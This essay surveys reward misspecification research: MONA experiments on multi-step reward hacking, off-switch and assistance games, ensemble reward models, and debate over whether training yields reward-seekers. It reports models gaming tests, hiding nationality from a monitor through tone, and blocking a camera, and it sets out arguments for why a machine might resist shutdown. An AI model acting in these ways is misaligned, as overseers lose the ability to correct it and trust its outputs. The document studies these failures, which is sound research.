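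The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, measured in bits. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance what the agent will be able to achieve. We can picture all outcomes sorted at random into 1/p lists, with the agent able to choose from only one. It will take the outcome with the highest proxy reward on that list. For that outcome to be safe with probability v, the proxy must put safe outcomes at the top of enough lists, and the designer has to supply the information for every list.

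If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designer wants a safe result half the time, each list requires about 4 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being achievable, the total is about 4 billion bits. The general theorem covers graded rewards and replaces s with the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

Four billion bits is half a gigabyte, less than many films take up. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the number of bits the theorem requires per list depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If a list requires terabytes, the safe share of outcomes is about one in 2 to the power of several trillion. This is conceivable if every possible log of future observations counts as an outcome, since nearly all such logs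 would be random noise. However, a designer could exclude the noise with one short rule.

The theorem excludes such rules because it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other. A second version groups similar outcomes and gives each group a single reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the total can stay just as large, because a group may not be much easier to achieve than a single outcome. But the groups are still independent, whereas a rule such as "people stay alive" sorts a huge number of dissimilar outcomes at once. Defenders of the theorem could answer that general rules have loopholes too. As Marklund and colleagues point out, a designer can fix any particular failure after identifying it, but there may be too many possible failures to list in advance.

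A critic could also object that the model assumes an agent that maximizes exactly and knows its environment completely, and that it treats what people want as unrelated to what is achievable. The designer must also fix the proxy before the agent learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues suggest that updating the proxy during use might help. They also acknowledge that developers often stop training early and deploy systems with frozen parameters, which don't explicitly optimize an objective. They leave the safety of such systems to future work. They say in their abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial methods produce. That seems too broad, because a reward model that rates one proposed answer scores an action rather than a state of the world.

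Whether a bad proxy does harm depends on how capable the agent is. An incompetent coding agent would struggle to get a single change to the grid's software accepted. In a further theorem, the agent maximizes λ times its expected proxy reward, minus its KL divergence from the best uninformed policies. This has the same form as the RLHF objective, with λ equal to 1/β. If some of the uninformed policies turn out better than others, then there is a proxy and a value of λ that produce better results than the contemporary value, however little information the designer can supply. This fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, although the theorem proves only that such a proxy exists, not that the result holds for every proxy.

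### Approving one step at a time

A team at Google DeepMind has tested a way to train agents on long tasks without rewarding early moves for late results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call the method myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the two kinds of training maximize:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

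MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much a step will help with the rest of the task, and the overseer makes it without seeing what the step leads to. An agent can still learn long plans if each step looks useful to the overseer. But the agent gets no extra reward for a step that only sets up a later cheat, even if the overseer would never have detected the cheat.

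The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps. It doesn't stop an agent from flattering a user in a single answer or misleading the overseer about the current step. An agent might also still cheat over several steps, because the method removes only the incentive that comes from this training.

In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. The MONA version earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality held-out tests, even though both versions trained on the same rewards. The researchers had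 told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, and they think the instruction subtly affected the training.

The second experiment used simulated loan applications. The model first summarized an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality always did, because the correct decision was to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones.

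The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, although the monitor found almost no mentions of it. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio" if she was Welsh and "very little disposable income" if she was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply and the MONA model's barely changed. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the ordinary model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead, so the monitor's penalty can't fully explain why it avoided explicit mentions. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid them.

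The third experiment was a small grid world in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first, earning the reward twice. Agents with a long enough planning horizon learned this trick, but agents that planned only one step ahead didn't. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates for a neural-network version, taken from the team's published data. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used the trick 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. Agents trained with MONA never used the trick and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

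Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game, expecting ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents tried collusion but didn't settle on it, so the game couldn't show whether MONA helps.

The protection works only if the approval doesn't depend on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen model made the final decision, and the approval for each summary depended on how that decision turned out. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to it. A prediction market could fail in a similar way if traders noticed the hidden clue, correctly expected a high reward, and raised the approval without anyone telling the overseer why.

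An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy whose merits the overseer can't see. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low rating. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer has perfect foresight, and that the agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval accurately reflects how well the expert would do from each point on. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead. They also warned that each step must be small enough for an overseer to judge, which could severely restrict a system that can do great harm in one step.

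In practice, the overseer would often be a learned model. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid world with two classifiers, one that predicted intended behavior and one that predicted cheating, and rewarded the agent with the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Longer training might have improved this, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has had little chance to discover how to cheat.

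## Would a reward model that knows its own uncertainty avoid these failures?

It would avoid some of them, but researchers use "uncertainty" for two things. In an assistance game, an agent is unsure what a person wants and treats the person's behavior as evidence, which can give the agent a reason to ask a question or leave its off switch alone. With an uncertainty penalty, a reward model gives each answer a score and an error bar, and training marks down answers with wide error bars, which only steers the policy away from those answers. Both methods can fail if the evidence about what people want is consistently misleading.

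### Learning a goal from the person who has it

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a number θ that only the person knows. Like Dewey's value learner, the robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates it. A robot that sees that someone wants coffee every morning should learn to fetch it for that person, without wanting any itself.

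The person is also a player, with a reason to teach the robot. In one example, the two make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts with no idea of its value. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. Seeing this, the robot would conclude that paperclips are better and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice lowers the value of the person's own items by 0.04 and raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

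The same idea works for a hand-written objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written reward function as evidence about the true one. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose a function that produces good behavior in the robot's training environment.

Suppose an engineer writes a reward function for a robot mower and tests it in gardens without ponds. The function has no penalty for driving into a pond. A function with a huge penalty would have produced the same behavior in those gardens, so the robot can't infer from the missing penalty that ponds are safe. When it encounters a pond, its estimates of the reward vary widely, and it plans a route around the water. This directly addresses edge instantiation, because the robot no longer assumes that whatever its designer left out is harmless. But it works only if the robot's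 candidate reward functions include some that penalize ponds.

### Why would a machine leave its off switch alone?

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty can change this. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The better of the other two options is worth max(E[U], 0), and

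E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Whatever the value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least the larger of E[U] and 0.

Suppose an action's utility U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. The person stops the action only when it would do harm, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

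This depends on the person's decision carrying information about U. If lightning switched the robot off 20% of the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the robot would do better to act at once. People's decisions carry some information about U but can be wrong. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

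If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (responsiveness of the person's decision) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot)

Responsiveness here means how much a small increase in U raises the chance that the person allows the action, averaged over the robot's beliefs. More uncertainty gives the robot more reason to wait, but designers can't make it as uncertain as possible, because it would no longer know which actions to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

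### What happens when the agent has learned enough?

The robot gains less by waiting as it becomes more confident that the action is good, and nothing once it is certain. If the probability of harm in the example falls from 20% to 1%, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9. The robot will then act without waiting if the person makes more than about 2% of decisions wrongly, or if asking for their attention lowers the value of waiting by more than 0.2.

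Yudkowsky's article on *updated deference* argues that a capable machine would do better to resist being switched off until it has learned its true goal. Suppose a machine thinks its true goal is either A or B, with equal probability. It can score 100 on either goal, but a plan for one scores 0 on the other, so guessing gives an expected score of 50. If people know the right goal and would score 70 on it by themselves, the machine prefers being switched off to guessing. But it can score nearly 100 if it resists, studies people until it knows which goal is right, and then acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a version of this problem. In their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, and they note that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

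We might try to prevent this by making the machine believe it can't learn the goal by watching people. But if people's behavior reveals nothing about the goal, the machine has no reason to think they would pursue it well after switching the machine off.

A machine that stops deferring once it has settled on a goal will do what people want if the goal is right, but if the goal is wrong, it will no longer accept correction. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* quotes replies from Russell, who says a machine could settle on a wrong goal only if its designers gave the true goal a probability of zero at the outset. Even then, he argues, a machine whose final goal gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had would probably serve them far better than their own efforts. He adds that a machine would need permission even to keep observing, unless observing were guaranteed to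 be harmless.

Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people can now write down would leave the machine with a goal whose pursuit would destroy everything they value. Russell's 99.9% describes what people would get after the machine had optimized its learned goal, so the figure is valid only if that goal holds up under optimization. Gans's example showed that even a reward model that looks accurate may not. Russell's argument also requires a starting set of possible goals broad enough to include one close to the true goal, and nobody has shown how to write such a set for human values in general.

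### What if the agent misunderstands the person?

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming mistake can remove a machine's incentive to obey a person. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has reversed a sign, and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice.

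The faulty machine causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so the expected result is negative however well they give orders. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine ranks continuing above shutting down. If engineers hard-wire it to shut down when ordered, the person can get an average of 0.9. But if the machine can avoid situations where someone can give that order, it will, and the expected result is negative again. A large reward for shutting down makes the working version shut down too.

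A defender of assistance games could reply that the machine should also have considered that the sign might be reversed. Carey answers that the machine would need to be uncertain about everything that might matter, which nobody can compute, so designers will have to use approximations, any of which could be wrong. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is badly mistaken. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. It argues that no single reward function can make a simple expected-reward maximizer meet five standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment of a broad class. It therefore uses separate reward functions for safety, which take priority over the one for the task.

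Consistently misleading evidence causes a similar problem even when the program has no bugs. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk on human motivation, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) treats reward signals as evidence about a hidden value. If the hidden value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, more experience doesn't correct the learner's estimate of that value. Raters who consistently prefer a confident wrong answer would mislead an assistance agent in the same way, unless it already had an accurate model of their mistakes.

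An agent can also have a good reason not to wait for a perfectly rational person, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show. A user wants to delete some files, and an AI has code for the job. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely:

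| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75. The user does best here when the AI sometimes acts without asking, because the AI knows which code it has and the user doesn't. If the AI could tell the user, the user could make every decision and average 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that allowing limited communication, or giving the user more information, can make the best AI policy defer less often. A designer therefore can't count on extra information to make an off switch more reliable.

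### A test with 10^400 possible goals

Assistance games also take a lot of computation to solve, because the agent has to plan for every goal the person might have and everything it might later learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced this computation exponentially by using the fact that the person already knows the goal. Experiments still remained small, usually with about ten possible goals.

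*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, the block-building video game, and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each incorrect change. Standard reinforcement learning mostly taught the assistant to do nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. When the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, it helped slightly more. They warn that an assistant rewarded this way might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

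AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to plan. For training, the researchers built a simulated person that combines behavior learned from 18 recorded sessions with five people and planning toward the goal. Over 1,000 test games, the simulated person placed or broke 245 blocks when building alone, 241 with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of each house.

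Human participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed other misplaced blocks.

This is good evidence that inference doesn't take a prohibitive amount of computation, and that a rough model of people can be enough for this task. It doesn't answer Carey's or Yudkowsky's arguments, because the researchers gave the assistant the correct rule for scoring any plan and trained it on houses from the same collection as the test houses. The study also doesn't show whether assistance games work better than RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues left out because it would have required people to judge single moves, such as whether stepping left is better than moving up.

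### Reward models with error bars

In ordinary RLHF, a reward model's score doesn't show whether the answer resembles anything in the model's training data. One remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in some way, such as the random numbers used to start their training. If their scores for an answer differ, at least one must be wrong, so training can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for the disagreement.

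In an invented example with three reward models, the penalty is one standard deviation of their scores:

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Average minus penalty | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Odd phrase that fools one model | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.08 | 0.1 |
| Unusual but excellent | 2.2, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| Padded with extra text | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.52 | 0.7 |

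Without the padded answer, a single reward model that gave the odd phrase 3.0 would rank it first. The penalized score prevents that bad choice by ranking the plain answer first, but it also places the plain answer above the excellent one, because the three models' scores for the excellent answer differ too.

The penalty fails when the padded answer is included, because all three models learned from raters who favored long answers. The models agree, so the padded answer wins easily. A hundred more models trained on the same comparisons would probably make the same mistake.

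Ensembles are most useful against errors that their members make independently. Suppose each of three models has a one-in-a-billion chance of overrating an answer by more than 1,000. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three do so is one in 10^27, and no realistic search will find such an answer. The chance is still one in a billion if their errors are identical.

In 2023, two groups tested ensembles of reward models in experiments with language models. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce overoptimization. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the members can share an error.

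Ensembles also require developers to train and run several large models. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, propose a single model that represents both the noise in people's judgments, which remains however much data developers collect, and the uncertainty about how much each feature of an answer should count, which more data can reduce.

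The model describes each answer by a list of non-negative features, multiplies each feature by a weight that is the same for all answers, and adds the products to get the reward. Both the features and the weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Suppose an answer has 0.8 of a feature that tracks accuracy and 0.6 of one that tracks length, with weights of 1 and 0.5. Its reward is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Training favors solutions in which most features and weights are close to zero. If it reduces the weight on length to zero, the reward falls to 0.8, and padding the answer no longer raises it.

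Duan and colleagues report that the method substantially reduces overoptimization and handles unfamiliar data better than strong alternatives. It tries to remove a shared bias, while an ordinary ensemble only detects disagreement. But if raters favor long answers, length helps predict their choices, so a preference for fewer features won't necessarily make the model ignore it.

### Caution without a reason to ask

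An uncertainty penalty leaves out the value of asking, as the off-switch example shows. The action was worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, for an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 12. An agent that subtracts one standard deviation values the action at −8, so it does nothing and gets 0. Acting at once would have been worth 4, and asking would have been worth 8.

The uncertainty penalty treats uncertainty as a fixed property of the action. An assistance agent can reduce its uncertainty by asking the person a question, which is valuable because the agent can use the answer. In standard RLHF, a clarifying question earns only the reward model's score for its text. A policy trained with a penalty may still learn to ask questions if raters like them, but its uncertainty gives it no reason to. It also has no reason to accept being switched off, although a policy that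 doesn't plan beyond its current answer has little reason to resist.

Developers can also use a reward model's uncertainty to decide what to ask people, as Christiano and colleagues did when choosing clips to compare. The training procedure selects these questions, and the policy is still trained only to maximize its score.

### Do developers use either approach?

Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey describes the standard published recipe as a single reward function with a KL penalty, which doesn't account for how sure the reward model is of its scores. The survey lists better measurement of uncertainty among the problems statisticians should work on. Duan and colleagues cite a good deal of research on ensembles and uncertainty penalties, but they too describe the usual reward model as giving a single score. Companies may use these methods without publishing them.

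Assistance games are further from use in language models. Laidlaw and colleagues call them poorly studied and only sketch how they might replace RLHF. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over several turns, and another language model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and fooling the simulated user wouldn't earn it a reward. But it could still earn a reward by fooling the judge, a learned grader like the ones that accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

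## Does training on a reward produce a system that maximizes it?

Training on a reward does not necessarily produce a system that maximizes it. Training makes high-scoring behavior more likely, but a policy can score highly without aiming for the score. It may aim for something that accompanied the reward during training, or have no aims at all. Assistance games and most arguments about explicit utility functions assume an agent that maximizes something, so they apply to a trained policy only if training produces such an agent.

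### What one training step does

Policy-gradient algorithms are the usual way to train language models by reinforcement. The simplest, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It runs the policy, records the action a that the policy took and the reward that followed, and adjusts the policy's parameters:

change in parameters = learning rate × reward × gradient of log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy gave the action, and the gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. The reward only scales the step. Most versions first subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that actions with worse results than usual become less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, is a refinement that limits how far the policy moves at once.

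Suppose a cleaning robot can put trash in a bin for a reward of 1, stand still for 0, or press its own reward button for 1,000. At first it bins the trash half the time, stands still almost all the rest of the time, and presses the button once in a billion trials. With one adjustable number per action and a learning rate of 0.1, binning the trash once raises the probability of doing so again from 50% to about 52.5%, regardless of the button's reward. Even if the chance of pressing the button stayed at one in a billion, the robot would have only a 0.1% chance of pressing it in a million trials. If it never does, training gives the same result whether the button's reward is 1,000, a million or nothing. An explicit maximizer that knew about the button would press it immediately to get the reward of 1,000.

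The robot ignores the button only because it has never pressed it. If it pressed the button by accident on its first trial, this bare version of the algorithm would multiply the odds of pressing it rather than binning trash by about e^150, and the robot would then do almost nothing else. A policy can also start taking actions it never tried in training, because one network computes all its probabilities and a change made for one situation affects similar ones. Denison's model, for example, rewrote its reward function even though its training had never rewarded doing so.

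Other algorithms do find rewards that nobody has sampled. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives the example of value iteration, which estimates the value of every state and repeatedly passes each estimate back to the states that lead to it. If each step back reduces the value by 10%, a reward of 1,000 that is ten steps away adds about 349 to the present state's value. An agent that followed such estimates would travel across the world for a drug it had never taken. Turner points out that no agent in the real world can learn this way, since one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

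### Optimized for a goal, or pursuing one?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because although a designer optimized it to keep water in a bottle, it doesn't search for ways to do so. A training algorithm is an optimizer, because it searches for parameters that earn more reward. The network it produces may also be an optimizer, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer and the objective it searches with its mesa-objective.

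"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a maze example to show how the objective an agent learns can differ from the reward it was trained on. The agent earns a reward for reaching the door in each of many mazes, and every door in training is red. When it later meets mazes with blue doors and red objects, it may head for either. Both aims would have earned full reward in training, so the reward doesn't determine which one the agent learned.

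In *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), Mikulik writes that a policy normally chooses each action without consulting the reward, which the training algorithm uses only between actions. He concludes that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, because a system can't pursue something it has no direct access to. That conclusion seems too strong. Employees work for bonuses they won't receive for months, and a policy that can predict fairly well how it will be scored could aim for the score in the same way.

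A toy model in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* suggests when training will favor a network that searches. Suppose the training algorithm has P bits of optimization to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different strategy. It can tune the network for each task, or it can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself on every task. The total for each task is:

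(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P, the total number of bits available, is 1,000, and each bit of search ability takes 20 bits to build. With 10 kinds of task, using all of P for tuning gives 100 bits per task, while using it all for search gives 50. With 100 kinds of task, tuning gives 10 bits per task and search still gives 50. This is why simple rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, while the best chess programs use search.

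Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. Training improves a network in small steps, so it may never build a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. Penalizing slow answers also makes training less likely to produce search. Today's reasoning models often write out and compare several approaches before they act. This looks like search, but nobody can yet determine what objective, if any, the models use to compare the approaches.

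### Turner's case against reward as the goal

Turner disputes the common assumption that a very capable agent trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. The cleaning robot would qualify if it reliably pressed its reward button and left the trash on the floor. He claims that deep reinforcement learning won't generally produce agents that value reward above all else. He also claims that a reward function isn't a kind of utility function, because its role is to change the agent, not to rate outcomes.

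Turner argues from the example of a robot rewarded for putting trash away. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is processing trash, floors and bins, and the reward strengthens the responses that got the trash into the bin. This process doesn't have to involve the idea of reward. By the time the robot understands that pressing a button produces its reward, it already cares about clean rooms. It can also predict that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing and stop cleaning, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons.

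The fact that training selects for reward does not show that it produces systems that seek reward because, as Turner notes, training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training task, training favors reaching red things exactly as much as it favors earning reward. Like MIRI, Turner also compares training with human evolution.

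Christiano objected in the comments that a policy with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Suppose raters favor the correct answer on 95% of questions and a confident mistake on the other 5%. A policy that always answers correctly earns 0.95 per question, while one that accurately predicts the raters and gives the answers they favor earns 1. If training tries both policies, it therefore pushes toward the second. If the raters never made mistakes, the two would earn the same. On this argument, grading errors reward bad answers and also increase the incentive for a policy to predict the grader.

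Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that training doesn't always select the higher-scoring policy. Training has other biases, such as penalties on complexity, and an agent that already cares about the task might avoid experiences that would change its values. An honest model, for example, might never try deceiving a rater. Daniel Filan, another researcher, doubted that this would last, because training in a complicated environment also rewards trying new things. Christiano's mechanism seems more likely wherever the grader makes frequent, predictable errors, since the agent has to protect its values every time, while training has to find the better-scoring answer only occasionally.

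In 2025, language models cheated on programming tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He maintains that he wasn't, because hard-coding the answers a test expects is specification gaming, which doesn't show whether the model values the score. He also counts Denison's experiment as support, since the model could rewrite its reward function and almost never did.

But Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. He had thought that reward-seeking could become an agent's main motive only if it appeared early in training, when the agent wouldn't yet know about reward. This fits a robot trained only with a reward button, but a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. It may already produce thoughts about reward, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. Its training text also includes many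 stories in which clever AI systems seek reward, and it may come to see itself as one of them. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

Turner's prediction would fail only if someone published a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage this, and that tries to influence the reward signal itself. A model that wrote every answer to suit its grader but never tampered with the grader wouldn't count. Such a model would still flatter users and hide its mistakes whenever it expected that to raise its score, so Turner could be right even if many of the problems people associate with reward-seeking occurred.

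A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it is trying to maximize reward either. If it writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may value the reward itself, want it as a means to something else, be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or be repeating how people write about AI.

### Systems that do maximize a score

Best-of-n sampling does maximize the reward model's score among the answers it draws. The policy and the reward model together form an optimizer, even if neither performs a search on its own. Turner limits his claim to policies trained with methods such as PPO, so best-of-n isn't a counterexample, but developers can still put a best-of-n system into a product.

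Programs that plan are a more contested case. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, looks ahead through possible moves and uses a network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that, because of this search, the whole system optimizes its reward, which is winning. With enough search, the program reaches the ends of games, where the true result replaces the network's estimates, and it will give up pieces to make a win more certain. Turner answers that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from the network, which learned from past results, so the system isn't optimizing the reward directly. Each is describing a different amount of search. With little search, the network's mistakes determine the move, but more search brings the program closer to Gwern's description.

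Gwern also argues that an algorithm like REINFORCE can train a policy that tracks reward without further training. Imagine a machine with two levers, of which only the left one pays. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever. If training stops and the payout then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one forever. But if the payout switches from time to time during training and the network has access to its recent rewards, it may learn to change levers after, say, five failures in a row. It will then keep doing so even after its parameters stop changing.

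This refutes any claim that policy-gradient training can't produce a policy that responds to reward. But in the lever task, the designers wanted the policy to pull the rewarded lever, so the result doesn't show that such a policy would choose reward over its task if the two conflicted.

Developers also select for reward, whether or not their policies have reward as a goal. They compare training runs, keep the versions that score best and look for algorithms that score higher. Suppose each of ten independent runs has a 5% chance of finding an exploit that scores higher than any honest solution. The chance that at least one run finds such an exploit is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If one does, a developer who chooses by score alone will keep a run that uses an exploit, though a developer who also reads the outputs might reject it.

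### Do capable systems have to look like maximizers?

According to another argument, a sufficiently capable system will behave like a maximizer of something, however it was trained. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives Yudkowsky's version. Suppose you would pay $50 to go from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go from there to San Jose, and $50 to go from San Jose back to Berkeley. You could spend $150 on taxis and end up where you started. An agent whose choices fit no consistent probabilities and utilities is open to similar losses. Strong optimization, including reinforcement learning, should remove any such behavior that is easy to detect, so people should not expect to predict specific inconsistencies in a very advanced agent. Yudkowsky adds that some designs may escape the argument and that a safety plan shouldn't depend on it.

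The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behavior maximizes some utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with a creature that just twitches. If a utility function assigns 1 to the exact history in which the creature makes those twitches and 0 to every other history, the creature maximizes it perfectly. So describing a system as maximizing a utility function doesn't show that it has a goal in any sense worth worrying about. Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) finds Shah broadly correct, but the issue more complicated than he made it look.

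*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it overlooks a connection between coherence and goals. Training usually grades results, and a policy that wastes money on circular taxi rides gets worse results, so training will tend to remove that behavior even if some strange utility function ranks taxi rides highest. This is a good reply, but it relies on developers' habit of grading results, a premise the theorems alone don't provide. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also agrees with Shah that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behavior, while the group's other article argues that there is still a force toward it.

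*There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step by denying that any theorem shows that agents must either look like expected-utility maximizers or risk choosing a strategy worse than another one open to them. The standard theorems assume, for example, that an agent can compare every pair of options. An agent that can't compare two jobs may still avoid losing out by refusing any offer worse than one it has already turned down.

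Even if capable systems do become coherent, that wouldn't make them maximize their training reward. Coherence is about how consistent a system's choices are with one another, and choices can consistently serve many goals besides that reward. The maze agent, for example, could pursue red objects with perfectly consistent preferences.

### Which worries need a system that pursues a goal?

Selecting outputs by their reward-model score is enough to cause Goodhart effects. Gao and colleagues found that quality fell when they selected too strongly for the score with best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy. The same decline can occur with a policy that has no aims.

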